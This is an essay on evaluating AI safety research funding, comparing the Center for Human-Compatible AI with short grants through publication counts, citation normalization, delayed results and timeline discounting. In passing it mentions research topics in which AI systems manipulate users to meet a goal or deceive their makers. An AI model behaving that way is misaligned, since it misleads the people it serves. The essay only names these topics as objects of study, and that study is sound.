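Larks's 2021 comments on CHAI show that reading papers can reveal things that counting them does not. In one paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and a co-author modeled a person who cares about many things and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out. Larks pointed out that two of the remedies they discussed require someone to know what was left out. He was more critical of an essay in which Andrew Critch described competition between AI companies ending in human extinction. Larks could not see how competition, which normally benefits customers, would lead to extinction. He also said when he had not followed a step, and he did not generally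 check proofs.

CHAI produced far too much for him to cover. He discussed the 12 pieces that interested him most and warned that his review understated CHAI's output more than any other organization's. He would have covered all the work of a small group that had written only one report. His selection probably also made CHAI's average paper look better than it was. He thought CHAI engaged with mainstream academic research better than many safety groups did, with the drawback that some of its research was not about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

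CHAI spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept its spending well below plan. Open Philanthropy's 2021 renewal averages $2.4 million a year. An evaluator who divided CHAI's 2021 papers by that figure would make it look about half as productive per dollar as one who used actual spending. (CHAI's 2020 spending was also below the $2 million a year that Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast required. This makes it less likely that the forecast came true, though spending may have been higher in 2018.)

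After this reading, Larks gave his own money that year to the LTFF. Many of the groups whose research he most admired were companies or already had enough money for their plans, and others disclosed too little for him to judge. He was deciding where the next donation would help most, and a good publication record is not enough to determine that.

In *Larks's Quick takes*, Larks (2022) announced on 30 August that he would stop writing his reviews because they took a lot of time and he had acquired many conflicts of interest. He also thought they had become less useful to small donors because large funders now dominated the field. If a large funder already supported an organization, a small gift would mostly save that funder money. If large funders had considered the organization and rejected it, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. If they had never heard of it, Larks probably couldn't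 help either.

Some readers thought this was a reason to continue, because the large funders might read the reviews and change their minds. Others had never used the reviews mainly to decide where to donate. One person who replied to the announcement in *Larks's Shortform* did not care where to donate, but used the reviews to catch up on research and gave beginners a dozen papers from each review. In the comments on Larks's first review, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, one reader welcomed help with a donation decision and another recommended it as an overview of the research. The reviews could be useful as a guide to the literature even if they ranked organizations incorrectly.

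### Which papers the grant may claim

An evaluator who wants a count that others can repeat has to begin with a rule for which papers belong to the grant. Three rules are common:

- *Acknowledgement* counts papers whose authors thank the funder. It is the most direct link to the money, but authors forget, and some funders don't insist. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which pays for staff and services at CHAI, is relaxed about getting credit, so papers it helped with may not mention it.
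- *Affiliation* counts papers on which an author gives the center as an address. It misses students who write only "UC Berkeley".
- *Authorship* counts everything written by people on the center's list of members. It misses little, but it includes work that has nothing to do with the center.

The choice makes a large difference at CHAI. In his 2023 progress report, Russell stated that student researchers published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023. The report also has a publication list, divided into Russell's own work and that of affiliates, research fellows and graduate students. Leaving out media articles, different rules give these totals:

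| Rule applied to the list | Papers |
|---|---|
| Every entry | 40 |
| Each paper counted once | 38 |
| Each paper counted once, without an entry that has no title | 37 |
| At least one author identifiable as a CHAI PhD student | 18 |
| The same, without papers presented at conferences after April 2023 | 12 |
| Entries under "Graduate Students" only | 11 |

Two papers appear twice. Russell's section lists a paper on beating superhuman Go programs as both a conference paper and a preprint. A paper on recommender systems that change what their users want appears under both Russell and graduate students.

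The figure of 18 depends on recognizing students' names, and some entries shorten the author list to "et al.", so the true number could be higher. None of the rules gives 32. Russell's figure may still be correct if the list is incomplete, but confirming it would require a list of the 32 papers.

Dates also complicate the count. Six of the 18 student papers were for conferences held between May and August 2023, after the reporting year had ended. Another is the journal version of a paper that Paria Rashidinejad had presented at a conference in 2021. Anyone adding up several years of reports could count that work twice, even if no single report listed it twice.

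The headings can also mislead. Russell's 13 entries are listed under "Journal Articles", but only three appeared in journals, and one of those was an opinion piece in *Nature* about autonomous weapons. Six of the 12 entries for affiliates are by Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist in Brussels who studies cooperation. He would presumably have written most of them without CHAI.

For a center grant, the most defensible rule is probably to count papers by people who had a paid post or a PhD place at the center, if they did the work during that time. For CHAI, the evaluator would list these people with their start and end dates, and put affiliated professors in a separate column. CHAI could then check and correct the list.

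### Sharing a paper among its authors

Under whole counting, a center gets one full paper whenever any of its people is an author. Under fractional counting, it gets

credit = authors from the center / all authors

The Go paper has 11 authors, of whom Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and Russell clearly belonged to CHAI. CHAI gets a credit of 1 under whole counting and 3/11, or 0.27, under fractional counting. Larks used a third rule, filing each paper under the first author's organization. CHAI would get no credit under that rule because the Go paper's first author, Tony Wang, was a student at MIT.

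Fractional counting matters most for papers with many authors. The list attributes a paper on harms from increasingly autonomous algorithms to "Micah Carroll et al.", but Carroll was one of more than 20 authors and not the first author. Whole counting gives his center as much credit for this paper as for one he wrote alone.

Whole counting also counts shared papers more than once when an evaluator adds up several grants. Lawrence Chan of CHAI wrote a paper on the alignment problem with Sören Mindermann and Richard Ngo, whose PhD the LTFF had funded. If CHAI and the LTFF each claim the whole paper, the total is two papers. Fractional counting gives CHAI a third and the LTFF at most another third. The LTFF might get nothing, since Ngo had already left his PhD for OpenAI.

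Fractional counting treats all authors alike, so a student who spent a year on the experiments gets the same share as a colleague who commented on the draft. It also lowers a center's score when the center brings in outside collaborators, which a funder might want it to do. It is still better for comparing grants, because the shares of each paper add up to one. An evaluator can report first-author papers alongside the fractional count.

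### Deciding which papers are about safety

Searching titles for keywords is quick but works badly. Of the 37 distinct papers with titles on CHAI's list, only one contains "safety" or "alignment" in the title. Interpretability is the study of how AI systems work internally, so an evaluator might also search for "interpretable". That would find two more papers, one on discovering what an AI planning system can do and one on diagnosing hepatitis B.

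Reading abstracts works better. Larks tried it on publications by the 2018 and 2019 classes of Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, which pays for PhDs. More than half of the fellows seemed to have no paper relevant to AI safety in 2019, 2020 or 2021, and only two had one he considered highly relevant. They were strong students at good universities, so a count of all their papers would probably have looked excellent. Open Philanthropy told him it did not intend the fellowship to be only for safety and partly aimed to build a community. Counting safety papers would therefore be a harsh test of the fellowship, but a reasonable one for a donor who cares only about safety.

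Larks was only one reader, and he was generally skeptical that work on present-day problems, such as biased algorithms, would help with existential risk. Another reader might count the CHAI paper on recommender systems as safety research because it is about a machine manipulating people to meet its goal.

A fair procedure would use a written definition and two readers who don't know which grant paid for each paper. Each reader would mark each paper as directly about safety, possibly useful for it, or unrelated. The evaluator would publish how often the readers disagreed and give the total with and without the "possibly useful" papers. Rashidinejad's papers would probably fall in that group, along with much of CHAI's other theory.

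### Adjusting citations for field and year

Citations can give an evaluator some idea of which papers other researchers used. Raw totals are misleading, because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and machine learning papers receive far more of them than legal scholarship does.

*The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (Zhuang and Acuna, 2019) estimates how citation counts vary with a paper's publication year. It analyzes 920,000 publications from 170,000 grants by two US government funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). After controlling for factors such as journal prestige and team size, it finds that each later year of publication was associated with about 6 fewer citations for NSF-funded papers and 9 fewer for NIH-funded papers. Comparing the citations of a 2017 paper from CHAI with those of a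 2021 paper from a short project grant would therefore measure the difference in age as well as any difference in quality.

The usual correction divides each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year:

*nᵢ* = *cᵢ* / *eᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the number of citations to paper *i*, and *eᵢ* is the average number for comparable papers. A score of 1 is average. Citation counts should cover the same period for every paper if possible, such as the first three years after publication.

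Here are three invented papers:

| Paper | Citations | Average for its field and year | Normalized score | Center's share of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 2018 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Law, 2021 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Machine learning, 2021 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first paper has five times as many citations as the second, but the second did better for its field and year. The average score is (1.5 + 2.0 + 0.5)/3 = 1.33. To allow for co-authors, the evaluator weights each score by the center's share *wᵢ*:

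average = Σ *wᵢnᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ* = (0.75 + 2.0 + 0.125) / 1.75 = 1.64

This average does not rise just because a center produces more papers. A funder who also cares about quantity can use the numerator, Σ *wᵢnᵢ*, which here equals 2.875 papers of average influence.

The score depends on which field the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator treated the law paper as machine learning, its score would fall from 2.0 to 12/20, or 0.6. Many AI safety papers could also go in either of two fields. The evaluator could instead treat AI safety as its own field, but then a large center would partly be compared with itself. If CHAI wrote a fifth of all safety papers and they were highly cited, they would raise the average used to judge CHAI.

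Averages can also mislead because a few papers get most of the citations. If nine papers score 0.5 and one scores 15.5, the average is 2.0, although nine of the ten are below average for their field. Zhuang and Acuna mostly avoided this problem by checking whether each paper was in the top 10% of funded papers in its field and year. By that measure, a center with one such paper in ten is doing as well as expected. But a paper just inside the top 10% counts the same as one that founded a new line of research.

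Small sets of papers give unreliable averages. In the NSF data, citations per paper still had a standard deviation of 68 after accounting for the factors in the model. At that level, the difference in average citations between two sets of 32 papers would have a 95% margin of error of about 33, which is more citations than many papers ever get. Citations may vary less among AI safety papers, but an evaluator should not draw strong conclusions from a modest difference between CHAI and a group of short grants.

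Zhuang and Acuna also found that publication counts and citations can give different results. The grants with the most unusual topics produced about as many papers as the others, but their papers were more often highly cited.

The evaluator should also remove self-citations, and possibly citations by close colleagues. A center with 25 PhD students has many people who naturally cite one another, while an independent researcher on a six-month grant has no such colleagues.

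### Why the measures favor centers

At a university, PhD students need papers to graduate, and professors need them for promotion. A person on a short project grant may only need to convince the next funder, who might accept a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. Turning that post into a conference paper could take months, a large part of a six-month grant.

Citation databases mostly cover papers, so much of what short grants produce scores zero. The LTFF grants described earlier paid for videos, a community center and people's time to study. Larks took forum posts seriously, and several of the pieces he reviewed in 2021 were posts. He also asked each organization which other organization it would most like donors to fund. They named the LTFF far more often than any other, although it had hardly any papers of its own. Some respondents may have hoped for LTFF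 grants, but Larks thought most were sincere.

CHAI's papers also reach a much larger audience. When its researchers publish on learning from human examples, engineers who build robots may cite the work without any interest in AI safety. Such citations show that the work was useful to someone, but they may also mean that it helped make AI more capable. Only a few hundred people who publish are likely to read a forum post on how an AI system might deceive its makers, so the post can change how all of them work and still collect very few citations.

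Unpublished projects are the hardest to judge, because the evaluator can't distinguish valuable private work from no work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, kept most of its research private while spending around $7.5 million a year. Larks complained that this secrecy made the institute very hard to judge. Charlatans will take advantage of donors who believe anyone claiming to have important secrets, but if donors refuse to believe such claims, researchers may publish things that are dangerous to reveal. In December 2020 the institute announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had been disappointing. A score near zero would therefore have been about right, but a donor could not have known that from the lack of papers.

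Judging by past output also favors older organizations, as Larks acknowledged. He thought new projects should be funded by people who know them well, and less expert donors should wait for a record they can check. Short grants usually go to people without such a record.

### Where the measures miss what centers do

Some safety research is hard to recognize because its authors wrote it for academic reviewers. Larks's example is a 2021 imitation-learning paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another university center. Michael Cohen and two co-authors described a system that copies a human teacher and asks for help when its plausible models of the teacher disagree. They proved limits on how much more likely a disaster becomes when the system acts in the teacher's place.

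One paper never uses the word "mesa", but its authors' forum post explained that it was about mesa-optimizers, AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. Larks guessed that the word was left out because of reviewers. He thought the paper was excellent but much harder to understand without the post. A keyword search would miss the paper, and so might readers who classified papers by their abstracts. Evaluators should therefore ask authors whether there is a plainer account of what the work is for.

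A center's methods can also spread without citations. CHAI researchers wrote *imitation*, a free software package for training AI systems from human examples. An engineer at an AI company could use it in private code without publishing anything. Larks observed in 2021 that more and more of the best safety work was happening inside companies, whose staff have less need to publish than academics do. An evaluator would have to look at downloads and interview people at the companies to find this kind of use.

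Publication and citation counts also miss policy work. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at CHAI, co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court on social media algorithms, which CHAI says was cited in oral argument. CHAI also credits Russell with a key part in getting recommender systems classed as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament's 2023 draft did class the largest social media platforms' recommender systems that way, but the final law did not, so an evaluator who relied on CHAI's May 2023 report would have counted an outcome that didn't last.

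Even with these omissions, citation measures probably still favor centers by a wide margin because of the advantages in the previous section. The measures miss some of a center's work, but they miss all the work from a short project grant that produced only a forum post.

### Whether to use citations at all

Many scientists think funders rely too much on citation measures. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks funders not to judge papers or scientists by which journals published the work. Its main target is the journal impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. A few highly cited articles can raise this average, so it is a poor guide to any single article. The declaration also asks funders to consider software and data, which would help short project grants in a comparison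 with centers.

The Leiden Manifesto of 2015, by five specialists in research measurement, is more favorable to numbers. Its ten principles allow evaluators to use metrics to support expert judgment if they adjust for field, avoid false precision and let researchers check the data about themselves. The manifesto also says that evaluators should judge a group against its own mission. For CHAI, that means counting safety papers separately, since its donors did not pay for general machine learning.

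Defenders of citation measures reply that expert judgment is unreliable too. Ludo Waltman, who co-wrote the manifesto, and Vincent Traag compared citation measures with expert ratings from the UK's national assessment of university research. They concluded that the two agreed quite well for whole institutions in physics, clinical medicine and public health, once they allowed for uncertainty in the experts' ratings. This supports using citations for a large department in a settled field. AI safety is a small field whose experts disagree about which work helps, so the result may not carry over.

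Larks gave a reason to distrust both methods. He thought academic peer review was extremely bad at stopping weak safety papers, many of which essentially proposed that a machine should learn ethics from data. He joked that such papers might at least raise the citation count of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 list of research questions. If he is right, some citations to good safety research come from papers that added nothing.

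Citations are still useful for finding papers that deserve a closer look, and for catching an evaluator who praises work nobody else has used. But a funder comparing CHAI with the LTFF would do better to pay people to read the work. Two readers could each review 30 randomly chosen pieces from CHAI and 30 from LTFF grantees, including forum posts and software, with the authors' names removed. At an hour per piece, that would take 120 hours, or $12,000 at $100 an hour. Experts would still recognize some of the authors. A random sample could also easily miss the most important result, so each side should nominate its five best pieces, and the readers should score those separately.

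## Comparing grants whose results arrive at different times

An early comparison favors short grants, whether the evaluator reads a sample of each side's work or counts each side's graduates. A short project grant has usually produced its result, or failed to, within about a year. A center's most important results may be people who applied to the university only after the grant began.

### Two timelines

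A researcher who receives six months of funding in January can finish in July and post the result by the end of the year. Turning it into a conference paper may take another year. Lee Sharkey's LTFF grant roughly followed this schedule, since it covered the year before his PhD.

A center has to hire people and work around the university's calendar. The August 2016 grant came too late for that year's PhD offers, so the first students CHAI could have attracted started in 2017. The table assumes a PhD of five or six years, up to two years as a postdoc for those who become professors, and another year before a new professor's first student starts.

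| Stage | After the 2016 grant | After the 2021 renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Award | August 2016 | January 2021 |
| First new class of PhD students starts | August 2017 | August 2021 |
| That class graduates | 2022–2023 | 2026–2027 |
| First independent posts | 2022–2025 | 2026–2029 |
| The graduates' own first students start | 2023–2026 | 2027–2030 |
| Those students graduate | 2028–2032 | 2032–2036 |

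A center produces some results before its PhD students graduate, because the students publish during their degrees and interns and postdocs stay for less time. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* describes most intern projects as leading to first-author workshop papers. CHAI's postdoctoral fellowships last two years, renewable up to three, according to its *Work With Us* page. Russell reports that CHAI added three postdocs and two graduate students in the year to April 2023. The postdocs could have left by 2026, but the two students would normally finish in about 2027 or 2028.

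Some results of short grants also take a long time to appear. Sharkey's literature review could be ready within a year, but if the grant's main effect was to make him a better doctoral student, evidence of that would take as long to appear as the evidence about CHAI. An evaluator who compares papers from short grants with careers from university centers will therefore exaggerate how much sooner short grants produce results.

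### What Open Philanthropy could see in January 2021

Open Philanthropy renewed its support four years and five months after the first grant, when the students who started in 2017 had been at Berkeley for less than three and a half years. Of the 16 CHAI graduates listed earlier, five had finished by the end of 2020, and all five had started their PhDs by 2016. The five known to have started later finished between 2022 and 2024. So at the time of the renewal, none of the students whom the first grant might have drawn to Berkeley had completed a PhD.

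Open Philanthropy had to rely on early signs, such as papers, new staff and its advisers' views. One such sign was the 2016 forecast about CHAI's budget and reputation, which could be checked after two years. It could also have asked current students what they planned to do next, but a fourth-year PhD student's plan is much weaker evidence than a job.

Donors outside Open Philanthropy relied on similar evidence. *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an undated recommendation from the donor adviser Founders Pledge, cites CHAI's research, internships, workshops, support for graduate students and influence on policy, nearly all of which are outputs or activities. The first reason it gives for recommending CHAI is that Open Philanthropy had already done so, which means the two endorsements are not independent.

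At least one large result appeared only later. Adam Gleave was still a student in January 2021. He went on to found FAR AI, which secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving was among the main supporters, so the money partly reflects its continuing good opinion of people it had already supported.

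Open Philanthropy could hardly have waited for proof before renewing the grant. In 2016 it had expected long-term support to help Russell recruit, and a center that might close in eight months cannot promise anyone a five-year PhD. But the renewal had the same problem as the first grant. Its five-year term ran until about January 2026, when the students who started in August 2021 had been at Berkeley for less than four and a half years.

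### How an early evaluation goes wrong

*Censoring* is the gap in the data when results have not had time to appear by the date of evaluation. Here are two invented programs that cost the same and eventually produce 12 equally valuable results each:

| Years since the grant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short grants | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
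| Center | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

At the end of year three, the short grants have produced ten results and the center one. An evaluator who divided cost by results then would conclude that the center cost ten times as much per result. After six years, the short grants have produced twelve results and the center five. The totals become equal only after ten years.

An evaluator can't use the year-three data to distinguish this center from one that will never produce a second result. A defender who says a center's results are still to come may be right, but could say the same about a center that will fail. The evaluator needs a way to tell the two apart before year ten.

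### Judging at the same age, or waiting

The simplest remedy is to judge every grant at the same age, which works well for grants of the same kind. If a fellowship's 2022 class has had four years to find jobs and its 2025 class has had one, the evaluator can compare the two classes one year after each finished. But this comparison leaves out three years of information about the older class.

Comparing a center with short grants at the same age is still unfair, because their results arrive at different speeds. Both programs in the table are three years old when the score is 10 to 1.

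Waiting solves the timing problem if the evaluator can wait long enough. For CHAI's first grant, it would have been reasonable to judge CHAI's PhD students in 2024, because those who started in 2018 would have had six years by then. To judge the students' own students, Open Philanthropy would have to wait until about 2030. But it had to decide before either date whether CHAI would have money in September 2021.

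Open Philanthropy could have made a smaller grant while waiting for more results. Continuing at the first grant's rate of $1.1 million a year for three more years would have cost about $3.3 million and postponed the decision on the other $8.6 million or so until 2024. By then all five of the later students would have graduated or been about to. But CHAI would have had to grow more slowly, and a three-year commitment is too short to cover a new student's PhD. The smaller grant might therefore have prevented some of the results Open Philanthropy was waiting to measure.

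### Using early indicators

A funder that can't wait can look for early results that predict later ones. For a center, these might include the number of students who move into safety research after arriving, or whether other groups use its methods. But an indicator may predict one outcome but not another, as publications would have in the Dutch study of early-career grants.

If older programs of the same kind have complete records, the evaluator can also scale up the early count:

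expected lifetime results = results so far / share of results that usually appear by this age

The invented center has one result after three years. If similar centers had typically produced a twelfth of their results by then, its estimated total would be 1 / (1/12) = 12, which is correct. But if that result had arrived a few months later, the estimate would have been zero, and a second early result would have doubled it to 24. Scaling up works much better in year six, when the center has five results. AI safety also has very few centers old enough to show what share of results usually arrives by a given year, and those that closed early may have left no records.

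If Open Philanthropy had forecast at the 2021 renewal how many of CHAI's students at the time would be working on safety in 2026, we would now know whether its early impressions of students were at all reliable, though the forecast would not have made the renewal decision easier.

### Using incomplete records

*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to follow patients, makes better use of incomplete records. Suppose that a program has trained 100 people, and the evaluator wants to know how many find a research job within three years. Some finished three years ago and others only one year ago. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier curve, estimates the chance of finding a job in each year from the people still being followed who do not yet have one:

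| Year after finishing | Followed, without a job at the start | Found a job that year | Chance of finding one | Record ends without a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 15 |

The share still without a job after three years is the product of the yearly shares who did not find one:

*S*(3) = (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.54

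An estimated 46% find a job within three years. Simply counting jobs would give 25%, because it treats everyone whose record ends early as not having found one. The Kaplan–Meier method includes someone who finished one year ago in the calculation for the first year, but not for later years.

The drawback is a wide margin of error, about 16 percentage points either way here, mostly because the third year has data on only 20 people. The method also assumes that people who finished recently will do as well in later years as earlier classes did. If thousands of fellows graduate in 2026 and compete for too few jobs, that assumption will fail and the curve will be too optimistic.

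The evaluator should count leaving a PhD without a degree as a final result. Removing students who quit from the data, as though their records had merely ended, means assuming they are still as likely as everyone else to finish.

For CHAI, survival curves would be reasonable for time to graduation and perhaps for time to a first job. CHAI or Berkeley would need to supply start and leaving dates for every student, including those who left without a degree. Neither the curves nor any other statistical method could show how many students CHAI's graduates will train, because hardly any graduates who started after 2016 have had time to train one.

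### How long papers take to collect citations

A *citation window* is the number of years after publication during which an evaluator counts citations. A short window gives an answer sooner, but it underrates some good papers. *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, measured novelty by whether a paper's references combined journals that earlier papers had not cited together. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most highly cited in the long run, but not in the first few years after publication.

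Some papers wait much longer. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), by Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, examined more than 22 million papers for signs of late recognition. The study draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, *c*₀, to its citations in its best year, *c*ₘ, which comes *m* years after publication. It then adds up how far the actual yearly citations, *c*ₜ, fell below that line:

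*B* = Σ [*c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀)*t*/*m* − *c*ₜ] / max(1, *c*ₜ), for *t* = 0 to *m*

A paper with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 citations in its first five years has a line of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so *B* = 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 0 = 12. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score zero. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between late-recognized papers and the rest, so an evaluator can't set aside a small group of papers as exceptions. The score also works only in hindsight, because in its fourth year the example paper still looks like one that almost nobody reads.

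Machine learning papers generally collect citations sooner, because researchers post preprints, which others cite before formal publication. Russell lists CHAI's paper on beating superhuman Go programs as a February 2023 preprint, and the *Financial Times* covered the work that month. The conference that published it was in July. For papers like this, a three-year window is probably long enough to distinguish widely used papers from ignored ones.

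A three-year window is less suitable for CHAI's theory or for its affiliates' papers in law and economics. Adjusting for field corrects for the usual delay in each subject, but not for a paper that gathers citations more slowly than others in its field. In late 2026, a three-year window also leaves out everything published since late 2023. An evaluator could report a three-year count for all papers at least three years old and an eight-year count for those at least eight years old, and see whether the ranking changes. For CHAI, the eight-year count would include only papers from about the center's first two years.

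### When a late result is worth less

So far a result in year nine has counted as much as one in year one. Many people in AI safety would reject that, because they think very powerful AI may arrive before then. A graduate who starts work after AI systems can do the research themselves, or after companies have already made the main decisions about how to control them, may contribute very little. An evaluator can allow for this with

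expected value = Σ *r*ₜ *p*ₜ

where *r*ₜ is the result in year *t* and *p*ₜ is the probability that it still matters by then.

Forecasters give very different grounds for choosing *p*ₜ. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, if a system could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to one day, its successors could complete ten-week tasks two years later and tasks of more than a year after three years.

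In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

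The two forecasts could both be right, because they are about different things. The AI Futures figure describes a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The institute asked about a very demanding standard, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI systems could complete year-long research projects decades before they met that standard. The evaluator still has to estimate when human safety research will stop mattering, since neither forecast covers that. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

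For a fast view, suppose that the chance of a result still mattering halves every three years, so *p*ₜ = 0.5^(*t*/3). For a slow view, multiply the institute's 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 to get a 40% chance by that year. That leaves a 60% chance that such AI has not arrived, and spreading the decline evenly over 24 years gives *p*ₜ = 0.6^(*t*/24). Applied to the invented programs, starting in 2026, the two views give:

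| | Short grants | Center |
|---|---|---|
| Results over ten years, unweighted | 12 | 12 |
| Expected value, fast view | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Expected value, slow view | 11.5 | 10.4 |

To be as valuable as the short grants, a center needs about 10% more lifetime results on the slow view and 2.7 times as many on the fast view. A funder who gave each view a 50% chance could average the values, which gives 9.5 for the short grants and 6.6 for the center, and would want about 45% more results from the center.

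Fast programs such as MATS have another advantage, which the formula leaves out. Their funder can learn within a year which grants worked and use that knowledge to choose better grants the next year. A funder of centers may make two five-year commitments before it learns much about what worked.

One reply is that the table stops too early for the center, whose graduates will go on to train students after the short grants have stopped producing results. Suppose the center produces one more result a year from year 11 to year 20. On the slow view, those ten results add 7.2 and raise the center's value to 17.6, well above the short grants' 11.5. On the fast view, they add only 0.3. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether a center's influence lasts that long, which is the part with the least evidence.

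The reply also depends on the assumption that short grants have no long-term effects. A fellow who finds a job after three months of training may supervise others for 20 years. Slow AI progress would then make the short program more valuable too, and the center's advantage would have to come from training better supervisors.

A funder that expects short AI timelines can still support centers. It could pay for postdocs, engineers and students already near the end of their PhDs, and fund fewer new PhD students. Short timelines reduce the value of a five-year PhD more than that of any other part of a center. An experienced professor's group can also start a project within a month.

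These weights are for decisions about the future. An evaluator judging what the 2016 grant has achieved already knows that people still needed safety researchers when the students graduated from 2022 to 2024, so *p*ₜ is 1 for those years. Whether Open Philanthropy chose well in 2016 depends instead on what it could reasonably have expected then.

### When CHAI's five-year term ended

The renewal's five-year term ended around January 2026, and Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced another grant to the center. The center may have received an unannounced grant, an extension of the old one, or replacement money from other donors.

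CHAI was at least still operating in 2026. UC Berkeley's January job notice, *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered a base salary of $124,200 to $156,000 for someone to lead research and mentor PhD students. The post was for one year and could be extended depending on performance and "continuation of appropriate funding". Universities often use such wording, so it is weak evidence of money trouble. CHAI also planned a four-day workshop for June, with about 250 people, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

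CHAI may also have had grant money left when the term ended. It spent only $1.25 million in 2021, and at that rate the $11,955,246 grant would have lasted more than nine years. Its spending probably rose after the pandemic, but some of the grant could still have been unspent in January 2026.

Other money supports people at CHAI without going through the main grant. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. PhD student Rachel Freedman won a fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CHAI, *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow*, 2024). Students with support like this could finish their degrees even if the center lost its largest funder, though new students might be harder to recruit.

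The funder remained willing to make multi-year grants to Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records a May 2025 award of $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy computing power. This grant paid for one lab to buy one thing, so it differs greatly from general support for a center.

Another likely source of money is the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34.33 million in total, including $919,000 for FAR AI and $548,000 for METR, both founded by people who had spent time at CHAI. CHAI is not on the list, but it may not have applied, and the list covers most but not necessarily all of the round's recommendations.

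CHAI's website lists Open Philanthropy as a sponsor under that funder's old name, so the entry could be out of date. The only annual report in the site's menu covers May 2022 to May 2023. Since then, three of the five students known to have started after the first grant have graduated or taken up their first posts, and the renewal has ended. There has been no public annual account of CHAI's spending or graduates in that time. CHAI could clear up most of this by publishing its main funders, its yearly spending and a list of PhD students with their start and leaving dates.

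## What studies of other sciences found about long and short grants

CHAI is a single center with 16 known PhD graduates, so its record alone is weak evidence about what center grants achieve. Medical funders have made many thousands of grants over several decades, and some of them kept data on the people they turned down. An evaluator can start from the effects that economists have measured there and then adjust for what happened at CHAI, giving more weight to the more precise of the two:

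estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *d*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Here *m* is the effect in other sciences, and *s* is roughly how far the effect in AI safety might differ from *m*. The center's data give an estimated effect *d*, with standard error *e*.

Suppose that center grants raise output by 20% in other sciences, and that the effect in AI safety is probably within about 20 percentage points of that. The estimate from one AI safety center's own data is an 80% increase, with a standard error of 60 points. Combining the two gives 26%, which is close to the figure from other sciences because the center's data are so imprecise. If the evaluator doubts that AI safety resembles other sciences and widens the range from 20 points to 60, the combined estimate rises to 50%.

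A result from biology is a good guide to AI safety if the funders chose similar people, if rejected applicants had similar alternatives, and if the same things would count as success in both fields.

### Long, flexible grants to leading biologists

The best-known evidence for long grants comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US charity. HHMI appoints scientists for several years at a time, usually renews their appointments at least once, and lets them change what they work on. The usual alternative, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant, is typically shorter and pays for a project the scientist described in advance.

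*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators with about 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on National Institutes of Health (NIH) money. It weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI investigators before their appointments. The HHMI investigators went on to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that did badly, and were more likely to change the direction of their research.

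If long grants encourage people to take risks, we would expect more hits and more failures. The rise in hits is stronger evidence of this than the rise in failures. Anyone who publishes 39% more papers will tend to have more of both, but hits rose by much more than total output.

The main objection is that weighting by past papers can't remove the selection effect. HHMI tries to pick people who are about to do outstanding work, and its judges may notice things that don't appear in a publication record.

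HHMI grants are longer than NIH grants, but they are also larger and have fewer conditions, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences matters. Myers and Tham (2023) make this criticism in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, and their data show that other comparisons of real grants have the same problem because longer grants tend to be larger. Among about 222,000 grants to major US universities, a grant that lasted one year longer was worth about $500,000 more on average. Fewer than 1.5% were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million.

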